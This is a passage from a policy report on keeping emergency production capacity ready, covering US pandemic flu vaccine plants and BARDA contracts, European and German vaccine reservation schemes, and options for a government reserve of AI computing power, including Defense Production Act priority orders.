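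The Holly Springs plant received no orders in its role as one of the three US centers, but it survived because it had flu vaccine to sell. A $156 million expansion, finished in 2022, added a syringe-filling line that serves the yearly flu season and would also help in a pandemic, according to Seqirus (2022). NCBiotech's *CSL Seqirus to make bird flu vaccine in Holly Springs* describes the plant as the world's largest producer of cell-based flu vaccine, with about 1,000 jobs.

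### The vaccine of 2009

The Holly Springs plant was still under construction when doctors found the first US case of a new H1N1 flu in April 2009, so the country depended mainly on vaccine grown in eggs. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on June 11. GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011) reports that HHS told states over the summer to expect 120 million to 160 million doses in October, but had allocated about 23 million by the end of that month.

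| Week | Estimated new US cases | Doses shipped |
|---|---|---|
| October 16 | 3.6–8.4 million | 5.9 million |
| October 30 | 6.2–9.2 million | 5.6 million |
| November 20 | 1.9–5.6 million | 8.6 million |
| December 18 | 0.6–0.8 million | 14.2 million |
| January 29 | 0.2–0.5 million | 3.1 million |

The weekly shipments totaled 119 million doses by the end of January, about the low end of HHS's forecast for October. Falling demand explains some of the gap, because states had less reason to order vaccine as the epidemic faded. About half of adults were willing to be vaccinated when the outbreak began, but only about 23 percent got the vaccine. Health officials in Fulton County, Georgia, canceled school clinics for lack of vaccine, and by the time it arrived, parents had lost interest.

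HHS had earlier paid two manufacturers to upgrade their plants, which doubled their capacity for H1N1 vaccine. Both companies told GAO that this let them start on the pandemic strain while still finishing the seasonal vaccine. Without the upgrades, they might have had to finish the seasonal vaccine first or abandon it.

### Why a running line still has to wait

Before a flu vaccine plant can start on a pandemic strain, scientists must prepare a candidate virus that matches the strain and is safe to handle. The manufacturer then grows this virus into a seed lot, uses the seed to make antigen in bulk, tests the result, and fills vials or syringes. A delay at any step can hold up the next, even when workers and machines are ready.

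CIDRAP's *Obama's science advisors outline plan for faster pandemic vaccine* reports that the seed viruses grew slowly in 2009. Sterility tests took two weeks. Potency tests, which measure how much antigen a batch contains, need strain-specific materials and could take 8 to 12 weeks to prepare. One of these materials is serum from sheep that the FDA immunizes. Filling was another bottleneck, and HHS later set aside about $50 million to expand it.

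The president's science advisers concluded that production had been three to five months slower than it should have been, Pharmaceutical Technology (2010) reported. By their count, the second wave began 18 weeks after the decision that the country needed a vaccine. The first doses arrived after 26 weeks, and there was enough for half the population after 38. But egg-based production normally takes at least 20 weeks to deliver its first doses, according to the White House's *Report to the President on Reengineering the Influenza Vaccine Production Enterprise*, so the vaccine would have missed the start of the second wave even if production had gone normally.

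Seasonal demand keeps plants open and their staff in practice, but it does little to shorten that wait. According to the same White House document, the old methods are generally adequate for the yearly vaccine, which has a small profit margin, so companies have little reason to pay for faster ones. The government has to pay for those separately.

Oshansky (2024), presenting for BARDA, listed the current goals as first doses within three months of a pandemic declaration, enough to meet public demand within four, and enough for everyone within six. BARDA expects each person to need two doses, or 660 million doses in all. The 150 million doses promised from Holly Springs would cover 75 million people, a little under a quarter of the population.

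### Bird flu vaccine, 2022 to 2024

The government can complete some of the slow steps before a pandemic. In 2022 BARDA ordered seed lots for an H5 bird flu vaccine made in eggs, in cells and by a third method that produces only the needed protein. It also ordered a seed lot and a bulk lot of a second H5 vaccine, made in cells. According to ASPR, the stockpile includes antigen from the branch of the virus that infected people in Colorado, Texas and Michigan.

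In May 2024, as the virus spread among US livestock, BARDA agreed with CSL Seqirus to put about 4.8 million doses of its bulk vaccine into vials. In October it awarded $72 million to CSL Seqirus, Sanofi and GSK to fill more doses and make more antigen. A separate award of $121.4 million enlarged a reserve of adjuvant to the equivalent of 40 million doses, according to CSL Seqirus.

These orders tested less than the 2009 pandemic did, because no H5 pandemic followed and no company had to produce at full speed. They show that BARDA could have a reasonably well-matched vaccine in bulk storage before an outbreak grew, and that companies with active flu plants would put it into vials on request. At two doses each, 4.8 million doses are enough for only 2.4 million people, less than 1 percent of the population. The adjuvant reserve would cover about a quarter of the 150 million doses promised from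 Holly Springs, so CSL Seqirus would have to make the rest of the adjuvant during the pandemic.

The seed lots may be worth more than the filled vials. Both lose value if the virus changes, but seed costs much less to replace and could let a plant deliver its whole output weeks earlier. A sensible stockpile would hold enough vials for the people who need protection first, such as health workers, and up-to-date seed to make vaccine for everyone else.

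### The mRNA cancellations of 2025

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines can also save time. They carry genetic instructions for part of a virus, so the manufacturer works from the virus's genetic sequence and does not have to grow the virus in eggs or cells. Testing and filling still take time.

HHS ended a contract with Moderna for an mRNA bird flu vaccine in May 2025. On August 5 it announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists another H5N1 vaccine, from Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch, among those projects. HHS also removed mRNA work from an existing contract with Seqirus and rejected or canceled proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and CSL Seqirus. A few projects near completion could continue.

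Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu," though the HHS announcement cites no particular study. HHS said it would move the money to vaccines with stronger safety records that keep working as viruses mutate, including whole-virus vaccines.

AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) quotes Paul Offit, director of the Vaccine Education Center in Philadelphia, who called the decision "just wrong" and the vaccines "remarkably safe and effective." He warned that the cuts could leave the country vulnerable in a pandemic. The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez said companies and researchers might no longer be able to count on the federal government to drive biomedical innovation.

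Later events favored the critics on flu. In June 2026 an FDA advisory panel unanimously supported Moderna's seasonal mRNA flu vaccine, which the agency had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). By mid-August the FDA had approved it, making it the first approved mRNA flu vaccine. Approval for seasonal flu does not establish how well an mRNA vaccine would work against a pandemic strain, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that such vaccines fail against flu. Mutation is also a poor reason for singling out mRNA vaccines, because egg-based flu vaccines need updating every year too.

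Most of the canceled projects were for development, so the United States lost future options more than working factories. The effect on preparedness could still be similar to that of neglecting the centers, but it came much faster because a new policy ended the work in one announcement. A later government that changed its mind would have to rebuild research teams and persuade companies that the next contract would last. The companies might reasonably ask for more money in advance.

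An approved seasonal vaccine gives Moderna a way to keep mRNA flu production active without BARDA, but it may not sell enough to support a large line. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) names public skepticism about mRNA and the timing of strain selection as possible limits on the vaccine's impact.

### What the two products must share

In August 2026 BARDA asked companies to bid for the next stage of its pandemic flu program. BARDA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2026) calls for "warm-base production capacity" that the government does not maintain alone. Bidders need either a licensed flu vaccine or both experience making one on a commercial scale and an application already with the FDA. Moderna would seem to qualify, although HHS said in 2025 that BARDA would start no new mRNA projects. Bids were due on October 30 and remain valid for 120 days, so awards could come as late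 as February 2027.

This design depends on the seasonal and pandemic vaccines sharing equipment, staff and regulatory approval. BARDA's terms require companies to make pandemic seed lots with the same facilities, equipment, processes and tests as their licensed or submitted vaccine, so the workers already know the process and the FDA has already examined it. If a company made seasonal vaccine in one building and kept a different process for pandemics in another, its seasonal sales would do much less to keep the pandemic process ready, because the second building would have the same problems as the idle centers.

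Few crisis products meet these conditions. No company was selling a human coronavirus vaccine before 2020, so yearly demand could not have kept a production line ready for COVID-19. Most of the missiles used in a war don't meet the conditions either.

Where the conditions do hold, the government's commitment can be very small. BARDA guarantees each winning company only $50,000 over a contract that could last ten years, and everything else depends on later orders. BARDA can also pay a fee when its work disrupts a company's commercial filling schedule, which explicitly addresses the conflict that worried the centers' customers. But the small guarantee gives BARDA little protection if seasonal demand falls. A company selling less vaccine might close a line, and BARDA would then have to cover the fixed costs itself or lose the capacity.

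BARDA is also exploring a way to avoid the switch between products. In June 2026, it asked companies about seasonal flu vaccines that would also give some protection against pandemic strains (BARDA, *Protection Before Day One Vaccine*, 2026). People vaccinated in an ordinary autumn would then already have some protection when a pandemic began, while manufacturers were still preparing a more closely matched vaccine.

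## Europe's reserved vaccine plants: EU FAB and Germany's pandemic preparedness contracts

Most diseases that could cause a pandemic have no yearly vaccine market like the one for flu. The European Union and Germany therefore pay companies to keep vaccine plants ready and to put government orders first in an emergency. The EU's network, EU FAB, reserves capacity for 325 million doses a year. Germany signed five contracts in May 2022 for a total of at least 400 million. By late May 2024 Germany had only three contractors left. One of them, BioNTech, confirmed in September 2026 that it would close three German plants after failing to find buyers.

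### From signature to delivery

The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's vaccine regulator, manages the country's reservation contracts through its Center for Pandemic Vaccines and Therapeutics (ZEPAI). A company that is not yet ready has up to two years to qualify, according to the institute's *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts Signed for Rapid Availability of Vaccines* (2022). The company draws up a preparedness plan covering raw materials, production lines and staff, and ZEPAI audits the plan.

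The federal government's reply to questions from parliament, *Aufgaben des neu errichteten Zentrums für Pandemie-Impfstoffe und Therapeutika* (Bundesregierung, 2022), sets out the main conditions. Each company must be able to make at least 80 million doses a year and must carry out the core steps at its own sites in Germany. It must secure its critical supplies through a supply network within Germany or the EU, or by keeping its own stock. It must also be able to start delivering in the fourth month after the government's first order.

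The readiness phase begins once ZEPAI finds that a company meets the conditions. It lasts five years, and the two sides can agree to up to three one-year extensions, according to Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ*. The company receives a yearly standby fee, which CHEManager's *Six Firms to Make Vaccines for German Emergency Supply* (2022) says was to start in 2024. Germany budgeted in 2022 for every year through 2029, so ZEPAI had less reason than BARDA to avoid declaring a plant ready.

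ZEPAI can inspect the plants itself or send an independent auditor. An audit can confirm that a company has the machines, staff and stocks it promised, but it is weaker evidence that the staff could learn to make an unfamiliar vaccine and deliver it within four months. A practice run with another company's product would test that directly, though it would add to the holding cost.

In an emergency, the government chooses a vaccine and orders it from one or more of the companies. The first order must be for at least 40 million doses, and orders to one company may not exceed 400 million in a year. The vaccine can be approved or still in development. If it is still in development, the company must seek approval and may start production in the meantime, but it cannot deliver any doses until the vaccine is approved. If the vaccine is still not approved a year after the first order, the company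 stops production and returns to standby.

EU FAB works in much the same way. The contractors keep their plants up to date, train staff, monitor their supply chains and stockpile materials where necessary, according to *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023) by HaDEA, the EU agency that signed the contract. After the EU recognizes a public health emergency, the European Commission decides whether to buy vaccines and activate the plants. The purchase contracts set the delivery deadlines.

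The European Commission's *EU FAB* (2022) lists two aims, to reserve capacity and to obtain a priority right. The reservation pays for a plant to stay usable, and the priority right lets the Commission go ahead of other customers when they compete for the plant. A government could buy the priority right alone, which ought to be cheaper, but the plant's upkeep would then depend on its ordinary sales.

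### What EU FAB reserves

EU FAB has four contractors, two of which are pairs of companies.

| Contractor | Country | Type of vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer Ireland Pharmaceuticals and Pfizer Manufacturing Belgium | Ireland and Belgium | mRNA |
| Bilthoven Biologicals | Netherlands | Vector |
| Hipra | Spain | Protein |
| CZ Vaccines and Reig Jofre | Spain | Protein |

Vector vaccines, like the two that Emergent made, use a modified virus, and protein vaccines contain a piece of the disease virus or a copy of one. Nobody knows which type will work against the next disease, so the Commission has reserved some capacity for each.

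The EU has about 450 million people, so 325 million doses a year is about 0.7 doses per person. If everyone needed two doses, the reserved plants would take nearly three years to make them. EU FAB can therefore protect the most vulnerable people early in a pandemic, but most of the population would depend on unreserved capacity.

### The fee per reserved dose

HaDEA's invitation to bidders, *EU4Health call to guarantee a fast response to future health emergencies* (2022), gives EU FAB a "yearly budget of €160 million," or about €0.49 per year for each of the 325 million reserved doses. But the Commission's factsheet for the same call describes the €160 million as the "overall budget." If it had to last four years (an assumed figure), the yearly fee would be only about €0.12 per dose. A yearly budget seems more likely, because €0.12 would be less than a tenth of what Germany budgeted per dose.

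Germany set aside up to €2.86 billion for 2023 through 2029. The yearly limit rises from €156 million in 2023 to a peak of €605 million in 2025 and 2026, then falls to €60 million in 2029.

| | EU FAB | Germany's five original contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | €160 million | Up to €605 million (2025 and 2026) |
| Reserved doses a year | 325 million | 400 million |
| Budget per reserved dose | €0.49 | €1.51 |
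| Reserved doses per resident | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Loss to avoid per pandemic | €4 billion | €15 billion |

The last row applies the insurance test with the same assumed 4 percent yearly chance of a serious pandemic as before. Germany's economy produces more than €80 billion a week, so €15 billion is less than a fifth of one week's output. A reserve that shortened a severe pandemic by even a few weeks could easily pass the test, but it is harder to judge whether the reserve would shorten one.

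All these figures are budgets, so actual payments may be lower. Germany's stricter terms, such as its rules on where companies make the vaccine and get their supplies, may explain part of the gap between the two fees. Some of the German companies also had to build or expand plants, whereas EU FAB invited bids from companies that already had enough capacity. At the peak, Germany budgeted about €121 million per contractor, roughly twice the top of BARDA's estimate for keeping one US center ready.

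The fee per dose also excludes the vaccine itself, which the German government pays for separately when it orders doses. The government said it could not estimate that cost because it did not know how many doses it would need or at what price. The fee also excludes companies' own investments and the cost of running ZEPAI.

More importantly, the calculation counts every reserved dose as usable. Three of Germany's five original contracts were for mRNA vaccines, with a combined capacity of 240 million doses. If only mRNA vaccines work against the next disease, the peak budget comes to €2.52 per usable dose. If only protein vaccines work, it comes to €7.56, because a single contract covered them.

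### Two of the five contractors leave

The five German contractors were BioNTech, IDT Biologika, Celonic and two partnerships, CureVac with GSK and Wacker with CordenPharma. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's May 2024 list no longer includes Celonic or the CureVac and GSK partnership.

CureVac and GSK had promised 80 million doses of mRNA vaccine a year, with access until 2029, according to Bionity's *CureVac and GSK Enter into Pandemic Preparedness Contract with German Government* (2022). They ended the contract on May 31, 2024. In a statement carried by TipRanks, they attributed the decision to "a rapidly changing epidemiological environment" after the end of the COVID-19 pandemic. They had consulted the health ministry and ZEPAI, and neither side owed the other anything further.

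The timing suggests that the partners may also have left because they could not qualify before the deadline. The contract allowed at most two years to qualify, and they left about two years after it began. CureVac was still finishing its new mRNA factory and needed regulators to approve it. The partnership also changed in July 2024, when GSK (2024) announced that it was taking over the development and manufacture of the flu and COVID-19 vaccines the two companies had been working on, and would pay CureVac €400 million upfront. CureVac would then have had a reserved factory but no rights to the vaccines it had expected to make there.

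It is unclear why Celonic left. In March 2022 the company had said that it would provide capacity for protein vaccines in Heidelberg until at least 2029, and that it could immediately start producing up to 80 million doses a year if required (Celonic, 2022).

The two departures reduced the reserved capacity from 400 million doses a year to 240 million, made up of 160 million doses of mRNA vaccine and 80 million of vector vaccine. Germany has about 84 million people, so two doses each would take 168 million. Full production under the three original mRNA contracts would have made that many in a little over eight months, while production under the remaining two would take more than a year.

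Germany also lost its only reserved capacity for protein vaccines. EU FAB has two contractors for these vaccines, including Hipra, which has one against COVID-19 on the market. But any doses Hipra made in Spain would have to serve the whole EU. In December 2025 officials from ZEPAI and HERA, the Commission's health emergency authority, discussed how the German and European contracts could work together, according to Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *ZEPAI Welcomes HERA Delegation for Exchange on the Future of Pandemic Preparedness* (2025).

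When a company leaves, the government presumably stops paying its fees, so the exit doesn't waste money the way an unused plant does. But the reserve can shrink whenever a company's plans change. Companies are most likely to leave when vaccine demand is low and their plants are losing money, which is when a government most needs the contract to keep them.

### BioNTech closes three plants

BioNTech, one of Germany's remaining contractors, bought CureVac, a former contractor, in a deal it announced in 2025. In spring 2026 BioNTech said it wanted to give up CureVac's home site in Tübingen and its own plants in Marburg and Idar-Oberstein. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Keine Käufer gefunden*, months of talks with possible buyers failed. Tübingen will close at the end of 2027, Marburg in early 2028 and Idar-Oberstein at the end of 2028. About 1,800 people work at the three sites.

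BioNTech's reasons included low use of the plants, excess capacity, the need to save money and its focus on cancer drugs. Demand for its only approved product, the COVID-19 vaccine, has been falling for years, and the company lost €1.35 billion in the first half of 2026. CureVac's founder, Ingmar Hoerr, accused BioNTech of deception, saying that the two companies had agreed to build a joint business.

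Marburg matters most for the reserve. The plant made mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 and plasmid DNA, a starting material for mRNA. It is unclear whether Marburg holds the capacity that BioNTech reserved for the government. BioNTech, which is based in Mainz, may be able to meet its obligation at another German site. If it cannot, the government will be left with IDT's vector vaccines and one mRNA contractor that has no vaccine of its own.

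The contract may also end before the plants close. The German terms started in April 2022. If BioNTech already counted as ready then, its five years end in about April 2027, before the first closure. If it took the full two years to qualify, they end in 2029, after all three plants have closed. A BioNTech executive's 2022 remark about supplying vaccine for health threats "by 2027" fits the earlier date, but CHEManager reported that the standby fees would start in 2024 and end in 2029. In early 2025, BioNTech still included income from the contract in its revenue forecast for the year.

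These closures show the limits of a fee better than the earlier departures do. A government contract worth roughly €100 million a year might have attracted a buyer for Marburg, but none came forward. This suggests that the contract could not be transferred with the plant, had too little time left, or paid too little to make up for the lack of customers.

A yearly COVID-19 vaccine could in principle have kept the Marburg plant in use, as flu vaccine did at Holly Springs, but it did not sell well enough. In October 2025, for example, 14 countries arranged to buy Hipra's COVID-19 vaccine together, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs joint procurement contract for COVID-19 vaccines* (2025). They can order up to 4 million doses over a period of up to two years, but do not have to order any. Those orders might give Hipra's staff some practice, but even the maximum is only slightly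 more than 1 percent of the doses EU FAB reserves for a single year.

Germany still has time to act before Marburg closes. It could pay for a smart shutdown, though the staff would leave and regulators would have to approve the plant again. In future contracts it could require several years' notice of a closure and an option to take over the equipment. Companies would presumably charge more for those terms.

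### Raw materials

The contractors' first problem in a pandemic may be getting enough supplies. A shortage of lipids, filters or disposable bags could limit production at several vaccine plants at once, as a shortage of rocket motors did for US missiles.

Germany requires companies to have suppliers in Germany or the EU for critical items, or to hold their own stock. This is stronger than a promise to monitor the supply chain, and ZEPAI can check it. But if all the contractors name the same European supplier, each can pass its own audit even when the supplier has only enough for one of them. To catch this, ZEPAI would have to compare the contractors' total expected needs with what the suppliers can make.

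Pfizer holds EU FAB's mRNA contract, and BioNTech holds one of Germany's contracts. The two companies jointly sell a COVID-19 vaccine. If the Commission and the German government both ordered mRNA vaccines, their contractors would probably need many of the same materials at the same time.

Stockpiled materials also expire. A busy plant uses its oldest supplies first and replaces them, but an idle plant has to throw them away when they expire. In its *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung am 15. Dezember 2025* (2025), Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, recommended keeping emergency stocks of protective masks with hospitals and wholesalers, where ordinary use makes them easier to rotate. The same principle favors storing vaccine ingredients at plants with commercial work.

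### A vaccine to make

A government with a priority right to a factory still needs the right to make another company's vaccine there. This is a particular problem for Wacker and CordenPharma, which make products for other companies. When the contract was new, BioProcess International noted that the partners had no mRNA vaccines of their own and that it was unclear whose they would produce. Wacker had earlier agreed to help make CureVac's first COVID-19 vaccine, but that deal ended in September 2021.

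Even if the inventor agrees, it would still have to teach the process to both Wacker, which would make the mRNA in Halle, and CordenPharma, which would wrap the mRNA in fatty particles and fill the vials. Emergent's failure in Baltimore showed the risk of doing this in a hurry. Contract manufacturers have the advantage that they can make whichever company's vaccine turns out best, while BioNTech has more reason to prefer its own.

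ZEPAI's early plans included making sure the government picks suitable vaccine candidates in time. In a 2022 presentation, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut said its goal was to create conditions under which pandemic vaccines could be available within three to six months. The opposition party AfD questioned such a timetable in parliament, noting that the COVID-19 vaccines had taken at least nine to 18 months to develop. The government replied that its four-month rule covers production and delivery, and that no vaccine reaches the public without approval.

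The contract can shorten the time between choosing a vaccine and having doses ready, but not the time scientists need to invent and test one. For a new disease, the government would do best to order about four months before it expects approval, so that the first doses are ready by then. If it orders much earlier and the trials fail, it may have to destroy the doses. The minimum first order is 40 million doses per company, so backing two candidates at two companies would commit the government to 80 million doses, even though one of the candidates might never be approved.

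The AfD also asked whether the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut could judge vaccines objectively while managing contracts to produce them. The government answered that contract audits do not replace the regulator's own inspections, that it had separated the two tasks within the institute, and that the law bars staff who approve medicines from having financial interests in the industry. Those rules address personal conflicts of interest more than the pressure on the institute when its own contractor is late in a pandemic. Separate agencies are no guarantee either, since BARDA and the FDA are separate agencies within the same US department and this did not prevent the trouble at Emergent. But the public could more easily trust a decision to release or reject a batch if a different body managed the contracts.

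### Borders in a crisis

According to the Bundesrechnungshof, export bans and production limits, especially in China, severely disrupted the supply of masks and other protective equipment in early 2020. Germany then bought masks from almost anyone who could supply them. It spent €5.9 billion on 5.8 billion masks, more than 3.4 billion of which have been or will be destroyed. The health ministry denies that it bought too many. The episode is a good argument for arranging supplies before a crisis, when a government can still negotiate over price and quantity.

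Both vaccine schemes guard against export bans by keeping production at home. Germany requires its contractors to perform the core steps in Germany, and EU FAB's vaccines are "to be fully produced within the EU," according to HaDEA's *EU FAB* (2023). A foreign government therefore cannot block exports of the finished doses, though it could still withhold an ingredient or spare part that the plants import.

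How EU countries would share doses is a more awkward question. The German contracts give the federal government the first claim. Even after the departures, they reserve nearly three doses a year per German resident, four times as many as EU FAB reserves per EU resident. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut said in 2022 that the contracts would make vaccine available in Germany and the EU. Other countries would have more reason to rely on that if Germany agreed with them in advance how many doses it would pass on, and when.

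The contracts also need continued funding from the national budget. According to the Bundesrechnungshof's *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 15* (2024), the draft budget for 2025 gave €959 million to prevention and health associations, the heading that includes these contracts. The original limit of €605 million for that year would have been almost two thirds of that amount. A fee of that size is an obvious target for savings when no pandemic is in sight, and the saving becomes easier to accept each time a company leaves.

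### Stocks held by the supplier

In spring 2026 HERA announced plans to try the idea on simpler products through "EU FAB+," a three-year, €34 million pilot for medical gloves and respirator masks. Suppliers will hold stocks in addition to reserving capacity, and the Commission will have a priority right to buy those stocks. After a purchase, the supplier must either refill the stock or reserve an equivalent amount of production.

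For vaccines, the same approach works only against diseases that scientists already know. HERA also plans to spend €16 million over four years on a reserve of experimental vaccines against Marburg virus and the Sudan type of Ebola. These vaccines are not yet approved for sale, but doctors could test them as soon as an outbreak begins. Starting a trial weeks earlier brings approval closer, and under the German contracts a plant cannot deliver a vaccine until it is approved.

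## Government computing power for AI: owning, reserving or claiming priority

Compute means the processors and data-center capacity used to train, run or test AI models. It can't be stored for a government the way extra gloves and masks can, because processor time that goes unused is lost. A government that might suddenly need a lot of compute therefore has to own machines, pay a company to keep some available, or hold a right to take over machines that other people are using.

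Taking over machines is more realistic for computing power than for missiles. Cloud companies, which rent out processors by the hour, have enough private customers to stay in business without government orders. In a crisis, the government's main difficulty would probably be getting priority over those customers.

### Why a government might need compute in a hurry

If researchers find a dangerous flaw that several developers' AI models might share, a government may want to test all of those models within days. After a serious incident, investigators may need to run one model many thousands of times to find the cause of its behavior. During a large cyberattack, officials might want AI systems to search hospital and power-company software for the weakness the attackers are using. This kind of work divides easily among many processors, so more compute brings an answer sooner, at least until staff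 can't keep up with the results.

The government could also lose compute it already depends on. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than half of federal agencies are adopting AI systems that act without a human operator. It describes the data centers that run these systems as targets for sabotage and military attack, and discusses the need for "continuity of compute." An agency that lost a data center would need replacement capacity for its ordinary services, possibly for months.

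The machines a government needs depend on who controls the model. A government can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on any suitable machine. A closed model normally runs on processors that its developer owns or rents, so government machines are of little use unless the developer provides a copy. Otherwise, the government needs a larger share of the developer's capacity to test the model faster.

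### What governments have in late 2026

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and AI tools. It began in January 2024 with private partners including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). It was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent program of the National Science Foundation.

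NAIRR depends on machines that other organizations provide. The National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* describes a new center that will coordinate these providers and run the website through which researchers reach them. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to operate it. That $7 million a year pays for coordination and support, and could not buy a large reserve of processors. But staff who already know which machines exist and who runs them could save time in an emergency.

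The US Energy Department's laboratories own much larger machines. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, opened to researchers in January 2025 with 63,744 graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work. Scientists compete for time on it to run simulations as well as AI.

Britain's AI Research Resource started with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia processors. The machines mainly serve researchers, but in November 2023 the government said its Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, would have priority access.

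### Plans for a reserve

The main US proposal is the *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. It would create a group of computing providers from government, universities and companies that the government could call on in a national crisis. It is modeled on the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium of 2020, whose members gave scientists studying the virus time on their supercomputers.

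The blueprint lists eight functions for the reserve, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSTC releases blueprint for COVID-inspired National Strategic Computing Reserve*. These include procedures for activating the reserve, ways to give researchers secure access to private data, and agreements on extra capacity and repaying members' costs. Members would also get incentives to take part between emergencies. The plan has moved slowly. NITRD lists an after-action report on a tabletop exercise, dated December 2024, and a workshop in March 2025. A tabletop exercise can show who would make each decision, but it does not test whether anyone can move real work onto the machines.

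The 2020 consortium is also a weaker precedent than it may seem, because members volunteered their machines when AI companies were buying far less compute. A cloud company that lent thousands of AI processors today would give up rental income, so the repayment terms matter much more.

Other proposals rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defense. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the President could use the Act to start a government-owned cloud if Congress did not fund one. The cloud's stated aims include more competition and public research, so crisis capacity would be a side benefit. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* argues that the Act could help the government secure computing capacity and other resources for AI development.

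The comparison with missile and vaccine production is ours, as are the cost calculations that follow.

### An invented example: 10,000 processors

Suppose a government buys 10,000 processors at $40,000 each and keeps them idle for emergencies. They cost $400 million. If they are useful for three years, that is about $133 million a year, before power and staff. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

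The processors' purchase price would come to about $1.50 per processor-hour if they ran continuously, but about $55 if they were used only for a single month-long crisis in three years. The government would then have to replace them. Over 20 years it would spend about $2.7 billion on processors, whereas artillery shells bought in the first year would still be usable at the end.

The alternative is to rent processors when a crisis comes. The table uses three assumed prices because cloud prices vary with processor type and contract length.

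| Assumed price per processor-hour | Renting 10,000 processors for a month | Use at which owning becomes cheaper | Yearly standby fee at 10 percent of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $15 million | 9.1 months a year | $18 million |
| $4 | $29 million | 4.6 months a year | $35 million |
| $8 | $58 million | 2.3 months a year | $70 million |

Even at $8, owning saves money only if a government would use the machines for more than two months every year, and power and staff would raise that threshold. A government therefore needs a reason other than cost to keep idle machines, such as secret work that cannot leave a government building or a fear that no cloud company will have room.

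Idle machines would also share some of the problems of the US vaccine centers. The machines' operators would get little practice, and they might not notice an outdated program or a faulty cable until the emergency. A small secure cluster that testers use every week would avoid most of these problems.

### Machines that researchers share

A government that already buys machines for research can, at little cost, add a rule letting it take them over in an emergency. If it took all 10,000 processors for a month, researchers would lose machine time worth about $11 million. At an assumed 10 percent chance of this happening each year, the loss would average about $1.1 million a year.

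The real harm is probably greater, because a month's delay can ruin an experiment or make a student miss a deadline. OODA Loop, summarizing 2020, notes that diverting computers to the pandemic delayed other science and engineering projects and might have harmed long-term competitiveness. A fair rule would set a time limit and give displaced users extra hours afterward. It should also specify who can declare the emergency, since an agency with a permanent shortage of compute would be tempted to declare one often.

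A developer may refuse to put a secret model on a research machine that thousands of scientists use, and a machine built for physics simulations may run the newest AI models poorly. But for open-weight models and much of the cyber work, using research machines is likely to be the cheapest of the four designs.

### Paying a cloud company to be ready

A government could pay a fee to reserve processors, as Europe does for vaccine plants, but it should be careful about what it reserves. Reserving 10,000 processors for a year at $4 an hour each and leaving them idle would cost $350 million, more than two and a half times the yearly cost of owning them.

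A cheaper contract would let other customers use the processors until the government needed them. Cloud companies already sell some capacity at a discount on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. A government could pay a standby fee for first claim on those processors, plus the normal rent whenever it used them.

The table assumes a fee of 10 percent, or $35 million a year at the middle price. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 10 percent, this arrangement passes the insurance test only if it avoids a loss of about $350 million plus the month's rent in each crisis. Keeping the idle machines has to avoid a loss of $1.3 billion. The 10 percent fee is a guess, and a company would charge more when processors were scarce or if it had to offer every interruptible customer a larger discount.

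A government that instead waits until the crisis to look for processors may find little to rent at any price if AI companies have already booked much of the capacity that cloud companies are building.

### How priority orders work

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act could get the government ahead of those customers without a yearly fee. Title I of the Act lets the government attach a rating to an order, and the supplier must then fill that order before lower-ranked work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.603 Procedures* lists two ratings, DX and DO. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated orders.

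A supplier generally has to accept a rated order. It may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order, according to the rule reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*. The rating gives the government priority, but the government may still have to pay high prices. If private customers are paying high prices for processors at short notice, their orders are the comparable ones.

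Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes this power to have government orders filled first from two stronger powers in Title I. The government regularly uses priority ratings in defense procurement, including for software and IT services, and their legality is well established. A priority rating for AI would give the government the same service as other customers, but sooner. That could be what testers of a closed model need, because the developer supplies both the model and the processors.

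The stronger powers let the President allocate materials, services and facilities and compel a company to accept a contract. They are largely untested, and the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. By default, a company may reject a rated order for a service it does not perform. A cloud provider would therefore have little basis for rejecting an order for ordinary processors, but it might be able to reject one for a specially built secure facility.

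The law soon becomes uncertain beyond that point, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its Claude AI models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein argues that the legality of this would depend on whether Claude without those restrictions counted as the same product on different terms or as a new product. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week.

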